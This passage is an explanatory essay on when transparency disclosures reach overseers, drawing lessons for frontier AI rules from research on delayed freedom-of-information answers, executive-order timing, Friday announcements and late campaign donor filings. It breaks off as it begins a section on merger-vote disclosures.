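# When disclosure comes after the decision: timing rules for AI transparency

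## Why the date of a disclosure matters

A transparency rule requires an organisation to tell outsiders what it is doing. Governments have long applied such rules to public agencies, election campaigns and arms exports. More recently, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written them for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Laws usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Most of these rules specify when to disclose information as well as what to disclose. A safety report published a month after a launch can contain the same facts as one published a month before, but it comes too late for readers to ask for the launch to be delayed.

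That reader is an overseer, meaning anyone outside the deciding body who can check or alter its decision. Overseers include regulators, legislatures, courts, voters, shareholders, journalists and independent testers, though they differ greatly in what they can do and how fast. For frontier models, the testers include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Outside bodies can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them early access, called pre-deployment access. Most other overseers rely on documents. The most common is the model card or system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier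 model.

### Three dates and a simple sum

What an overseer can do with information depends on three dates: when the information first exists, when it reaches the overseer, and when the decision becomes hard to reverse. A developer cannot report test results before running the tests. The decision becomes hard to reverse because contracts, customers or copies of the product have accumulated. This last date may differ from the official one. For example, a company may commit itself to a product launch weeks before the launch date.

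Disclosure before the decision informs an overseer while the decision is still easy to change. Disclosure at release comes on the day the decision takes effect, so the overseer has no time to act first. Anything later is disclosure after the decision. Some rules add a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass after the disclosure before the decision may take effect.

A subtraction gives the room that any particular date leaves:

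*notice left = (date the decision becomes hard to reverse) − (date of disclosure) − (time the overseer needs to act)*

Suppose an overseer needs 21 days to read a safety report, consult experts and seek a change. If the developer discloses the report 30 days before the decision becomes hard to reverse, the overseer has 9 days to spare. If the developer publishes it on release day, and the decision becomes hard to reverse that same day, the overseer will finish three weeks too late, however good the report is.

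Suppose the developer still discloses 30 days before launch but signs its main distribution contracts 15 days before launch. Signing makes the decision hard to reverse, so the overseer has only 15 of the 21 days it needs. Or suppose the last safety test finishes ten days before launch. An earlier reporting deadline would then produce a report without that test's results. Only a waiting period long enough to push back the launch would give the overseer both the results and the time to use them.

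The deciding body can also influence how much time an overseer needs. In *Hiding in Plain Sight?*, Gersen and O'Connell (2009) examined 25 years of evidence on when US federal agencies announce their decisions. They concluded that timing rarely hides a decision, because agencies must publish almost all of them and somebody is usually watching. But they argued that awkward timing can still make decisions harder to monitor and respond to, and so influence which interest groups keep up.

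A positive result means only that the overseer has time. An overseer with nine spare days but no legal power can only object in public, and one without technical staff may not know what to object to.

### What a developer can still undo

Deployment means making a model available for use. Internal deployment serves the developer's own staff and systems, while external deployment serves customers or the public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from closed systems that a company keeps to itself, through hosted access, to models that anyone can download. The developer of a frontier model may stop at any point on this spectrum, and deployment becomes harder to reverse as access widens.

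| Stage | Who has the model | What the developer can undo | Main cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The development team | Everything: it can stop, retrain or shelve the model | Computing time and money already spent |
| Internal deployment | Staff and internal systems | Access, at once | Lost productivity; work the model has already done remains |
| Limited release | Selected testers or customers | Access, safeguards and the plan for a wider release | Delay |
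| Public release of a hosted model | Anyone who signs up | Access and safeguards, but not the outputs users already hold | Disrupted customers, lost revenue |
| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Only the developer's own offer of further downloads | No payment brings the copies back |

Internal deployment is technically easy to reverse, but outsiders may not know that a model has been deployed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research and development, with limited external oversight.

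Limited release is valuable because it produces new information while the decision on full release is still open. Beta tests and gated access let a relatively small group use a model first. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers can then watch for unexpected uses and adjust their safeguards before a full release.

The developer of a hosted model keeps considerable control over it once it is public. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model, as one developer suddenly did in June 2026. Hosted models also change after release, so the dates of those changes matter too. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that governance frameworks often tie new duties to a "material" or "substantial"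 change without clearly defining either word. A developer can therefore alter a model that overseers have already examined and leave them unsure whether they were owed notice.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user, but a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety report on the original model is therefore of little use for judging modified copies.

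Releasing a model's weights is itself a large disclosure because, as Tse and colleagues stress, outside researchers can then audit the model and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. But the release cannot be undone, so overseers may get their best view of the model only when it is too late to stop it. A government review that does not cover open-weight releases therefore misses the one stage where a decision cannot be reversed.

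### The argument for early notice

The theory of disclosure dates comes largely from the study of government agencies. An agency knows more than legislators do about how it is carrying out the task they gave it. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, argued that procedural rules keep agencies close to what the enacting politicians wanted without requiring those politicians to watch. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why correcting an agency after it has acted often fails.

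In their model, three actors bargain over two dimensions of policy, but a single scale from 0 to 10 is enough to show the main point (the numbers are invented). The House of Representatives wants a policy of 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8, and they compromise on 5. The agency then carries out 7 instead. The House and Senate would both prefer to return to 5, but the President vetoes the correction because 7 is closer to 8. Leaving aside the chance that Congress overrides a veto, the agency can choose any policy between 2 and 8 without being reversed, because at least one of the three will always prefer its policy to the compromise.

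Suppose the agency overreaches and carries out 10. All three now want a correction, but they cannot get back to 5. The President is two steps away from 10 and three from 5, so will sign nothing lower than 6. The agency's move has changed what the politicians can agree on. This holds even if they monitor the agency perfectly, which is a problem for anyone who relies on full disclosure after the event.

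The remedy McCubbins and colleagues describe is to make the agency move slowly and in public. In what US law calls formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change and invite comments. Often it must also publish a provisional rule and invite more. It then holds a hearing where interested people may testify and cross-examine witnesses, and it must set out the evidence for its choice. Politicians therefore hear about the change while the old policy is still in force. McCubbins says in *Abdication or Delegation?* that the broader Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 serves the same end, because it prevents an agency from surprising elected officials with a completed decision when the agency's supporters are already mobilised.

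A President who likes an agency's policy change after it happens would presumably have liked it beforehand too. The 1989 article argues that early notice still helps because nobody has yet organised to defend the change. Legislators can also agree to block all such changes while they do not know whom the next one would favour, for instance by forbidding the agency to spend money on them. This is a good argument, but it means that early notice helps only if there are allies with the power to act on it.

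Early notice also favours some interests over others. McCubbins concedes that elaborate procedures favour groups with the money to take part in them. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) traces the 1946 law to New Deal Democrats who expected to lose the presidency and wanted to make their policies harder to change. Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Class 11* sets out the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter's objection that agencies respond to procedures strategically and keep the advantage of moving first.

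### The argument for finding out later

Before the 1987 article, McCubbins co-wrote the best-known defence of overseers who wait for complaints, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). It distinguishes two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, such as access to information and the right to sue, and step in when somebody does.

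Waiting for complaints takes less of legislators' time than searching for problems, and it directs that time to problems that constituents care about. It also lets legislators take credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress has not abandoned its duty just because it rarely searches for problems itself.

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Public notice of a proposed rule helps people sound an alarm, which they can do before or after a decision. The arguments differ over harm that is discovered only once a policy is in force. In that case, McCubbins and colleagues say, an alarm deters an agency only if the politicians who hear it can credibly threaten to undo the decision or punish whoever made it.

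Where that condition holds, the prospect of later disclosure can influence how officials act before a decision. Officials who expect bad conduct to bring exposure, a smaller budget or the end of their career have reason to behave well from the start. The same should be true of a company that must publish its test results, provided the duty is certain and somebody reads them. The veto model above also assumes a single encounter, and its authors acknowledge that repeated dealings produce more complicated results. Legislators who cannot reverse this year's decision may still be able to make next year's harder.

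Late information can also improve the next decision. In the summer of 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, and Congress ordered the road safety regulator to build a system for collecting data on defects by mid-2002. The regulator was slow to act. After critical questioning at a House hearing in 2002, it finished the first phase within nine months, and two years later it issued the first recall based on the system.

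Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, tells that story and then tests whether it is typical. He collected 14,431 agency "infractions", meaning criticisms of agencies in inspectors' reports, government audit lists and newspaper editorials, and checked whether each drew a congressional hearing within a year and whether it recurred the next year. Infractions that drew a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not, which is a modest effect. Feinstein found that committees hold hearings mostly where a threat of new legislation is credible, so the figure describes late oversight backed by some power. It also concerns conduct that an agency can repeat or stop.

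The remaining use of disclosure is to support penalties. To fine an organisation, a court or regulator needs a record of what the organisation knew, promised and did, and part of that record cannot exist until after it has acted. A fine may compensate victims and warn other developers, but it cannot undo the download of a model.

### Telling the public and telling a regulator

The date of disclosure can differ from one overseer to the next. A developer may brief a regulator in confidence 30 days before launch and tell the public, including journalists, only on launch day. Frontier AI rules use both channels. Charnock and colleagues distinguish public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that developers owe under laws including SB 53.

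Secrecy has legitimate uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reasons that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give commercially sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure. A regulator may therefore receive more information than the public, and earlier. The same report argues that public disclosure is much more likely to lead to accountability, because journalists, civil society groups and academic researchers can work on the problem alongside governments. It adds that transparency alone does not repair harm.

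A confidential report also prevents outsiders from raising concerns in time. If the regulator lacks the staff to read the report or the will to act on it, nobody else knows there was anything to complain about until the model is in use.

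## Public records released late or on quiet days

When a report is confidential, the public has to rely on a regulator. Freedom-of-information laws, also called access-to-information laws, let people ask a public body for its records directly. The body must usually answer by a deadline, but its officials control how fast they search, who reviews the records and when they send the reply. Officials have more choice when they publish something without being asked, and can pick a Friday evening or a day when other news dominates.

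Some political advisers have tried to time releases to avoid attention. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) cites a memo from 11 September 2001 in which the British government adviser Jo Moore called it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo shows intent in only one case, so researchers have compared large numbers of requests, orders and announcements to learn how common such timing is and whether it works.

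### Canadian requests from journalists and parties

Canada's Access to Information Act took effect in 1983. Officials handling a request are not supposed to consider who is asking or why. *Two Challenges in Administration of the Access to Information Act*, by the public administration scholar Alasdair Roberts, describes how several departments handled requests in practice. In the public works department, records staff sent the minister's office a weekly list of new requests. Ministerial aides and communications staff picked out the "interesting" ones, which routinely included requests from journalists and opposition parties. For the most sensitive, communications staff prepared answers to likely press questions, and the minister's office reviewed the records before release. The department's access coordinator told a public inquiry that this sign-off often took about 20 days.

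Roberts measured the delay in two studies. The first covered 2,120 requests that the federal human resources department completed between 1999 and 2001. The second covered 25,806 requests that eight federal institutions completed between 2000 and 2002. He used statistical models to isolate the effect of who was asking from other influences, such as the size of the request. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he gave these estimates of the extra time:

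| Department | Extra days for a journalist | Extra days for a political party or member of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Human Resources Development | 22 | 24 |
| Citizenship and Immigration | 48 | 34 |
| Foreign Affairs | 20 | 45 |

In the human resources department, a "sensitive" tag added another 14 days. The larger study found delays for journalists or parties in six of the eight institutions.

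Delays of this size can mean that an overseer gets records only after the decision. Suppose a journalist asks the immigration department for records 60 days before a vote in Parliament. An answer within the Act's basic 30-day limit leaves at least 30 days to publish the records and prompt questions. An answer 48 days past that limit arrives 18 days after the vote.

It is harder to say whether delay was the purpose. Ministers reasonably want to prepare for questions in Parliament, which takes time. A former research director for the governing Liberals did complain in 2002 that a committee of ministerial aides and senior communications officials spent much of its weekly meeting discussing how to delay or thwart requests, but this is one insider's account.

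Canada's Information Commissioner, who handles complaints under the Act, later reached more cautious conclusions than Roberts. The Commissioner examined 21 institutions after newspapers alleged that secret rules were slowing their requests. The Office of the Information Commissioner's *2008-2009 Systemic investigations* could not establish that such rules existed or that the government systematically discriminated against the media. But it found that institutions that labelled requests as sensitive tended to delay them for unacceptably long periods, and that academics, lawyers and parliamentarians also faced delays. Both accounts agree that officials chose to give politically risky requests special handling, and that this handling was slow.

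### Mexican requests from opposition areas

Mexico's public data on information requests leave out the requester's name and occupation but include the municipality. In *The Political Logic of Government Disclosure*, Berliner, Bagozzi and colleagues (2019) used the municipality to test whether federal agencies gave worse answers to requests from areas that had voted against the governing party. Officials often knew more about the requester than the researchers did, because the request system showed some officials the person's name and address.

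Opposition areas might send harder requests, so Berliner and colleagues used software to sort requests into 20 topics by their wording. They compared only requests to the same agency, on the same topic, in the same year. They also adjusted for factors such as the request's length, legal language, words typical of newspaper stories about corruption, and the agency's recent workload. They excluded Mexico City, where media and campaign groups cluster, and some smaller categories, which left 456,747 requests from 2003 to 2015.

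Requests from a municipality where the governing party had won 25% of the vote were 4.9% more likely to take more than 20 working days to answer than requests from one where it had won 75%, and 13.5% more likely to take more than 40. They were also 19.8% more likely to draw the reply that the information did not exist, which agencies can give with little justification. These increases are relative. Only about one request in ten took more than 40 working days, so the difference is roughly one extra late answer per hundred requests.

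The bias appeared in topics such as public spending, policing and procurement, but was almost absent in topics of mainly private interest, such as how to apply for a benefit. This suggests that officials were protecting the government from embarrassment more than rewarding its supporters. At the state oil company, Pemex, the same comparison showed a 31.1% higher chance of waiting over 40 working days, though Berliner and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a separate test.

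The presidency also changed parties in 2012, so each municipality could be compared with itself before and after the change. Areas that had supported the outgoing party tended to get worse answers once it lost power, while areas that had supported the new one got better answers. Fixed differences between places cannot explain that shift. Officials were sometimes open about their reasoning. In a 2007 survey of 1,221 senior federal staff, 53% felt justified in withholding information they suspected someone would use to attack their agency.

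The Canadian and Mexican data do not show how close in time each request was to a decision. *Measuring Government Openness Through Freedom of Information Requests* (2025) comes closer to showing this for US state and city agencies. People often send identical requests to many agencies at once, so the study can compare agencies that are about to face an election with agencies that have just had one. In places with high corruption, agencies were less open before elections, when the information would have been most useful to voters.

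### Executive orders before busy news days

US presidents choose the day they sign an executive order, an instruction to the federal government that has the force of law without a vote in Congress. The public normally sees the text only after the president has signed it, so this is disclosure at release.

Djourelova and Durante examined 1,647 presidential orders from 1979 to 2016. They measured each day's competing news by how long the evening television news spent on its three leading stories, excluding stories about the orders or their subjects. Under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress, presidents signed more orders just before days dominated by other news. Five more minutes of competing news the next day was associated with a 2.3 percentage point rise in the chance of an order, from a base of 10%.

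They found no such pattern when the president's own party controlled Congress, which makes sense if presidents are trying to avoid hostile reactions. They also found none for orders that dealt with routine government operations, responded to emergencies or had been discussed in the press beforehand, or for orders signed during a president's first 100 days. Competing news mattered more the day after signing than on the day itself. First-day coverage tends to carry the president's own statements, while second-day coverage more often includes criticism from Congress.

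The best evidence of planning is that the pattern came entirely from news a White House could have anticipated, such as a sports final or a foreign election. Unpredictable events such as earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings also filled the news, but presidents were no more likely to sign orders just before them. Some of the predictable news concerned the president, so the White House may sometimes have created the distraction itself.

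Five more minutes of competing news cut the airtime for presidential orders by about 75%. But television rarely covered orders anyway, and Djourelova and Durante put the share at about 1.4%. Under divided government, coverage was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in disapproval of the president. Presidents therefore seem to time orders to avoid an increase in disapproval that is small on average. Congress and the courts seldom overturn an order, so most orders would probably have survived better coverage.

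### Friday announcements and the selection problem

Share prices give a finer measure of attention, because they show how strongly and quickly investors respond to company announcements. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) compared 8,166 earnings announcements made on Fridays with 135,417 made on other weekdays between 1995 and mid-2006. They measured how far each company's reported earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, then compared how share prices moved after the best and worst surprises.

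The immediate response to earnings announcements was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other weekdays, the delayed response was 70% stronger, and trading volume was 8% lower. Investors seemed to miss some of the news before the weekend and catch up later. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, also reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of forecasts, which suggested that managers were hiding bad news.

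Companies choose when to announce, and those that choose Fridays may differ from the rest, which is a selection problem. The invented figures below show how this can create a Friday effect even when investors are equally attentive every day. The percentages are the average price response to a surprise of a given size.

| Type of company | Monday to Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Closely followed | 60 announcements, 10% response | None |
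| Little followed | 20 announcements, 6% response | 20 announcements, 6% response |
| All companies | 9% average response | 6% average response |

The average response to Friday announcements is a third weaker only because closely followed companies never announce on Fridays. Little-followed companies get the same response on every day of the week.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, tested for this in two steps. They first compared the responses on Mondays to Thursdays to companies that had made at least one Friday announcement and companies that had made none. If Fridays caused the weak response, the two groups should have looked alike on those days. They differ in the table (6% against 10%), and they differed in the real data too. Companies that had used Fridays drew weaker responses all week, for all five kinds of announcement studied: earnings,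 mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues.

The next analysis excluded companies that never announced on Fridays and compared Fridays with other days among the rest. The middle row of the table shows this comparison, with a difference of zero. The Friday effect also disappeared in the real data.

DellaVigna and Pollet had anticipated the objection. Their results held up when they adjusted for company size, date and the volatility of earnings surprises, though they conceded that no study could fully control for differences between companies. Vedrashko (2016), in a summary of the reply, argues that such adjustments cannot settle the question because nobody knows which traits lead a company to announce on a Friday. Comparing a company's Friday announcements with its own announcements on other days avoids the need to identify those traits, though the company may still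 save a particular kind of news for Fridays.

The Friday effect remains disputed for earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that correcting for selection removes the US Friday effect for everything except earnings. They find no Friday effect at all in Australia, where companies must disclose important information promptly instead of saving it for a scheduled date.

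Even if Fridays do not distract investors, managers may believe they do. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found that companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. The researchers judged that only these evening announcements showed deliberate opportunism, and found that insiders then traded in the direction of the news. This is fairly good evidence that a small group of companies timed their news deliberately, but the evidence that Fridays in general reduce attention is weak.

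Any study of disclosure dates has a selection problem, because developers that publish late may differ from those that publish on time. If late model cards, such as the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, draw little response, those differences could be the reason as much as the delay itself.

### Delay without a motive

Many late answers have more ordinary causes, such as the volume of requests. Canada's federal institutions received 202,915 requests in 2024–25, 83.3% of which went to the immigration department, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Observations on the state of the access to information system (2024-2025)*. The Centre for Free Expression, citing official statistics, reports that institutions answered more than 35% of requests after the legal deadline, the worst result on record.

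Special treatment of journalists cannot explain a figure that high. Beeby notes in *A shrinking landscape for transparency* that the media filed almost 5,600 requests that year. Even if every one had been answered late, they would have made up only about one in twelve late answers.

Individual complaints show that delays can have ordinary causes. In *Transport Canada (Re), 2026 OIC 35* (2026), the Information Commissioner traced a delay largely to an office that did not promptly start its search, and then to a building fire. At Parks Canada, a specialist handed over records a month after the answer was due, and no one worked on the file for long periods. The agency replied ten months late. But the Office of the Information Commissioner also found that the agency's plan had set aside 11 weeks for internal approvals, and Roberts located the political delays in long approval stages.

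Officials also blame the people who complain. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, argued in a briefing note that complaints had risen 317% in five years and that three people had filed 71% of the new ones. Beeby published the note in *Complaining about access-to-info complaints*. The workload may be real, but Roberts found that the same office had flagged about a third of its requests for special attention in 2003.

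A backlog should slow similar requests equally, whoever sends them, while political handling slows the risky ones. The Canadian and Mexican comparisons are therefore more informative than national averages. In the Mexican estimates, doubling the number of requests an agency had received in the previous 30 days raised the share of answers that took more than 40 working days by about one percentage point. This is roughly as large as the gap between strongly pro-government and strongly opposition areas. Workload and politics therefore both matter, and a government that wants slow answers can get them by understaffing the records office.

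### Whether any decision changed

Some officials delay or time disclosures on purpose, and a crowded news day reduces coverage. It is much less clear whether any decisions would have turned out differently. To find out, a researcher would need to know when each decision became hard to reverse and what overseers would have done with earlier information. The Canadian and Mexican studies examine only the response, and the work on executive orders examines only news coverage and approval ratings.

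Drug safety alerts, which are a health regulator's warnings about newly discovered side effects, are a rare case where the effects of release timing have been measured. They come too late for patients already harmed but can still inform a doctor's next prescription. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) found that people shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media and that 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would cut serious drug-related complications by 6% to 15% and drug-related deaths by 22% to 36%.

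Those are large effects for a change of day, and selection may explain part of them. Companies that had lobbied the US regulator were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts announced on a Friday. This suggests the timing may have been deliberate, but also that the drugs in Friday alerts may differ from those in other alerts.

Djourelova and Durante also cite two 2018 studies that found members of the US Congress were more likely to side with special interests over their constituents when other events dominated the news. Individual members do not control when votes take place, so these studies provide little evidence about deliberate timing. But they suggest that being watched at the moment of decision can affect how politicians vote.

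Officials who expect disclosure may also change what they write down without changing the decision. Charles Guité, who ran the Canadian sponsorship programme at the centre of the public inquiry, told a parliamentary committee that his team kept minimal records in case somebody requested them. It is uncertain how common this is. Roberts notes that in 2001 Canada's National Archives expected to find that the access law had damaged federal record-keeping, but found no evidence that it had.

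## Filings that reach voters too late

The studies of records requests could rarely measure how close in time each answer came to the decision it concerned. This is much easier with elections, because the law fixes the date, nobody can take a vote back, and campaign groups report their money on a published timetable. Researchers can therefore count how many days late a filing is.

### The reporting calendar

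The late filings in US federal elections come mainly from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Super PACs report their spending quickly but name their donors only in periodic reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of filings, groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the deadline is 24 hours for spending of $1,000 or more.

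The table applies the filing deadlines in the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)* to a hypothetical committee in the general election of 3 November 2026.

| Date | Event | What voters can learn about the new committee |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Period covered by the pre-election report ends | Nothing, as it does not exist yet |
| 15 October | The committee registers, receives $5 million and starts advertising | How much it spends and on which candidates, within 24 hours |
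| 22 October | Pre-election report due | Nothing more, as the committee owes no report |
| 3 November | Election day | Nothing more |
| 3 December | Post-election report due, covering 15 October to 23 November | Who gave the $5 million |

The committee can advertise for 19 days before the election and not name its donors until 30 days after it, too late for voters to use the information. Even a committee that files on 22 October gives voters only 12 days to read its report before election day, and early voters get less.

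An existing committee can use the same gap by waiting to spend. A quarterly filer owes a pre-election report only if it put money into the election during the period that report covers. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that outside groups delayed visible moves until after 14 October for this reason. Many of those moves became public on 3 December.

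White Mountain PAC used the gap in New Hampshire's Republican Senate primary of 13 September 2022. Campaign Legal Center's *Secret Spending Keeps Popping Up in Our Elections* records that the PAC registered on 30 August, six days after the cut-off, and spent over $4.6 million supporting Chuck Morse. On 15 October, after Morse had lost, the PAC disclosed that most of its money came from a national Republican super PAC and a donor in Wyoming.

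Congress could close most of this gap. Candidates' campaigns must already report contributions of $1,000 or more within 48 hours during the last 20 days before an election, so fast reporting of donors is practical.

### Highway 31 in Alabama

The best-known late filing concerns Alabama's special Senate election of 12 December 2017, between the Democrat Doug Jones and the Republican Roy Moore. A super PAC named Highway 31 appeared about a month before the vote. It spent $5.1 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

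Highway 31 formed before the cut-off and filed a report before the election, but the report listed no contributions. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported that media firms had extended the committee $1.2 million in credit, so it could advertise before it had any donors to name. More than five weeks after Jones won, a second report listed $3.2 million from Senate Majority PAC and $910,000 from Priorities USA Action, two national Democratic groups.

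Those names might have mattered to voters, because Jones was trying to keep his distance from Washington. Some voters could have learned them shortly before the election, when Politico named both groups as Highway 31's founders. Its story, quoted by Election Law Blog, cited officials familiar with the arrangement. Senate Majority PAC confirmed its role to the Associated Press only after the vote (*Senate Majority PAC backed Jones' winning Alabama campaign*).

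By then voters could do nothing about the result until the seat was next contested in 2020. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Highway 31 had avoided naming donors by listing its advertising as debt, Courthouse News reported. No one can know whether an earlier filing would have changed the result, partly because groups supporting Moore also hid their donors until after the vote, as the Center for Public Integrity found.

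### How often this happens

Several organisations have counted "pop-up" super PACs, which form or start spending shortly before an election and name their donors only after it. ProPublica tracked spending in congressional primaries by committees that first named their donors after the vote. Its wider count, *Super PACs with Delayed Disclosure* (2018), covered all spending before a committee's first donor report. The Campaign Legal Center examined the end of the 2018 general election. The Washington Times (2020) reported a count by OpenSecrets, a research group.

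| Period | Committees | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 congressional primaries | Not given | $9 million | ProPublica |
| 2018 congressional primaries and special elections | Not given | Over $15.6 million | ProPublica |
| Count updated in December 2018 | 66 | $17.5 million | ProPublica |
| Final stretch of the 2018 general election | At least 17 | $29.3 million | Campaign Legal Center |
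| Nevada caucuses to 17 March 2020 | At least 11 | Nearly $24 million | The Washington Times |

These figures do not form a single trend. The Campaign Legal Center included committees that had named some of their donors before the vote, which may be why it found more money in a shorter period than ProPublica did.

The practice grew sharply in 2026, and both parties were using it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *'Pop-Up' Super PACs Spend Record Sums* (2026). In the Illinois primaries, three new committees named their donors only after voting ended, according to The Intercept (2026). Many people had already suspected that the committees were fronts for the pro-Israel group AIPAC, but campaign finance records confirmed the link only after the vote.

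Another committee, Lead Left, registered on 24 April and spent over $3.1 million supporting left-wing candidates in Democratic primaries in Texas and Pennsylvania. On 20 June it disclosed that all its money came from a Republican-aligned group, according to Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*. Republicans apparently hoped to face weaker opponents in November. The tactic could fail even when the donors were hidden. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* reports that Galindo, whom such committees supported in Texas, lost the Democratic runoff, and that the party's House campaign committee credited public scrutiny of her for the loss.

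In June 2026 two Democratic members of Congress proposed a bill requiring committees to disclose donations of more than $1,000 within 48 hours during the last 20 days before an election. HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026) gave the bill little chance of becoming law quickly. The bill would close most of the gap, though a committee that received money the day before the vote could still name the donor the day after.

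Voters would learn little from an earlier filing if the donor it named were itself a front. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) cites a New York Times report on a cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the midterm campaign. The PACs attributed at least $26 million to a nonprofit that had formed only weeks before and does not have to name its own donors.

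### Whether earlier information changes votes

Survey experiments suggest that people use donors' names when they see them. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested reactions to an outside group's attack advertisement. Participants who also saw information about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, likewise found that naming donors weakened attacks by unfamiliar groups. But the researchers showed participants the names, while most voters in a real campaign would learn them only if journalists or opponents publicized them.

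A Brazilian anti-corruption programme provides a more direct test of timing. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they had spent federal money, and released the findings to the media. Because of the lottery, some voters learned about their mayor before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others only afterwards. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared the two groups across 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election.

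EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations* reports that mayors audited before the vote were on average 3.6 percentage points less likely to win, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the effect depended heavily on what the auditors found. Where they reported two corrupt practices, publishing the report before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by seven points, and where they reported three, by almost 14. Where they found no corruption and the town had a local radio station, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points.

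Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already assumed some corruption and changed their minds only when an audit report showed more or less than they expected. This finding is good evidence that the date of a disclosure can determine whether an official keeps office. It applies less clearly to disclosures of campaign donors, because a donor's name is usually weaker evidence against a candidate than an auditor's finding of fraud.

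After the 1976 US election, the newly created FEC audited the 1976 campaign finances of a random group of House incumbents and published the results before the 1978 election. About half of the audits found major violations. Grose and Wood (2021), in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior*, used the random selection to estimate how exposure affected incumbents' election results. In a summary for Good Authority, they reported that members with violations did about five percentage points worse in their next election than members who were not audited.

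Comparing exposed violators with everyone else would raise the same selection problem as the Friday announcements, but choosing whom to audit at random gets round it. Suppose audited members as a group did 2.5 points worse than the rest, and half of them had violations. If a clean audit costs no votes, exposure must have cost each violator five points. (The 2.5 is invented to show the method.)

That condition may not hold exactly. Audited members made one more trip home on average, and violators made three more. Grose and Wood suspect that even members with clean audits feared voters would not understand that the FEC had chosen them at random. The audits also took place soon after Watergate, when voters were unusually alert to campaign finance abuses. Other research on later decades, which did not use random audits, found no link between campaign finance scandals and vote share.

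The audits came too late for voters in 1976 but in time for those in 1978. This supports the argument that late disclosure can still improve the next decision, if there is one. Congress later withdrew the programme's funding.

Even disclosure just before an election may come too late to affect some decisions, because parties have already chosen their candidates and potential challengers have decided whether to stand. In *The Effect of Sustained Transparency on Electoral Accountability*, Grossman, Michelitch and Prato (2020) note that efforts to inform voters before elections have had mixed results. They argue for publishing information about politicians' performance early and regularly throughout the term, so that it can also influence who runs.

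### Extra disclosures before merger votes

The strongest evidence against early disclosure comes from mergers. When a US company agrees to be bought, its shareholders receive a document describing the deal and then vote on it. Lawyers routinely sue on shareholders' behalf, alleging among other things that the document leaves something out. Most settlements provide extra disclosures before the vote, and the court awards the lawyers a fee for the benefit to shareholders.

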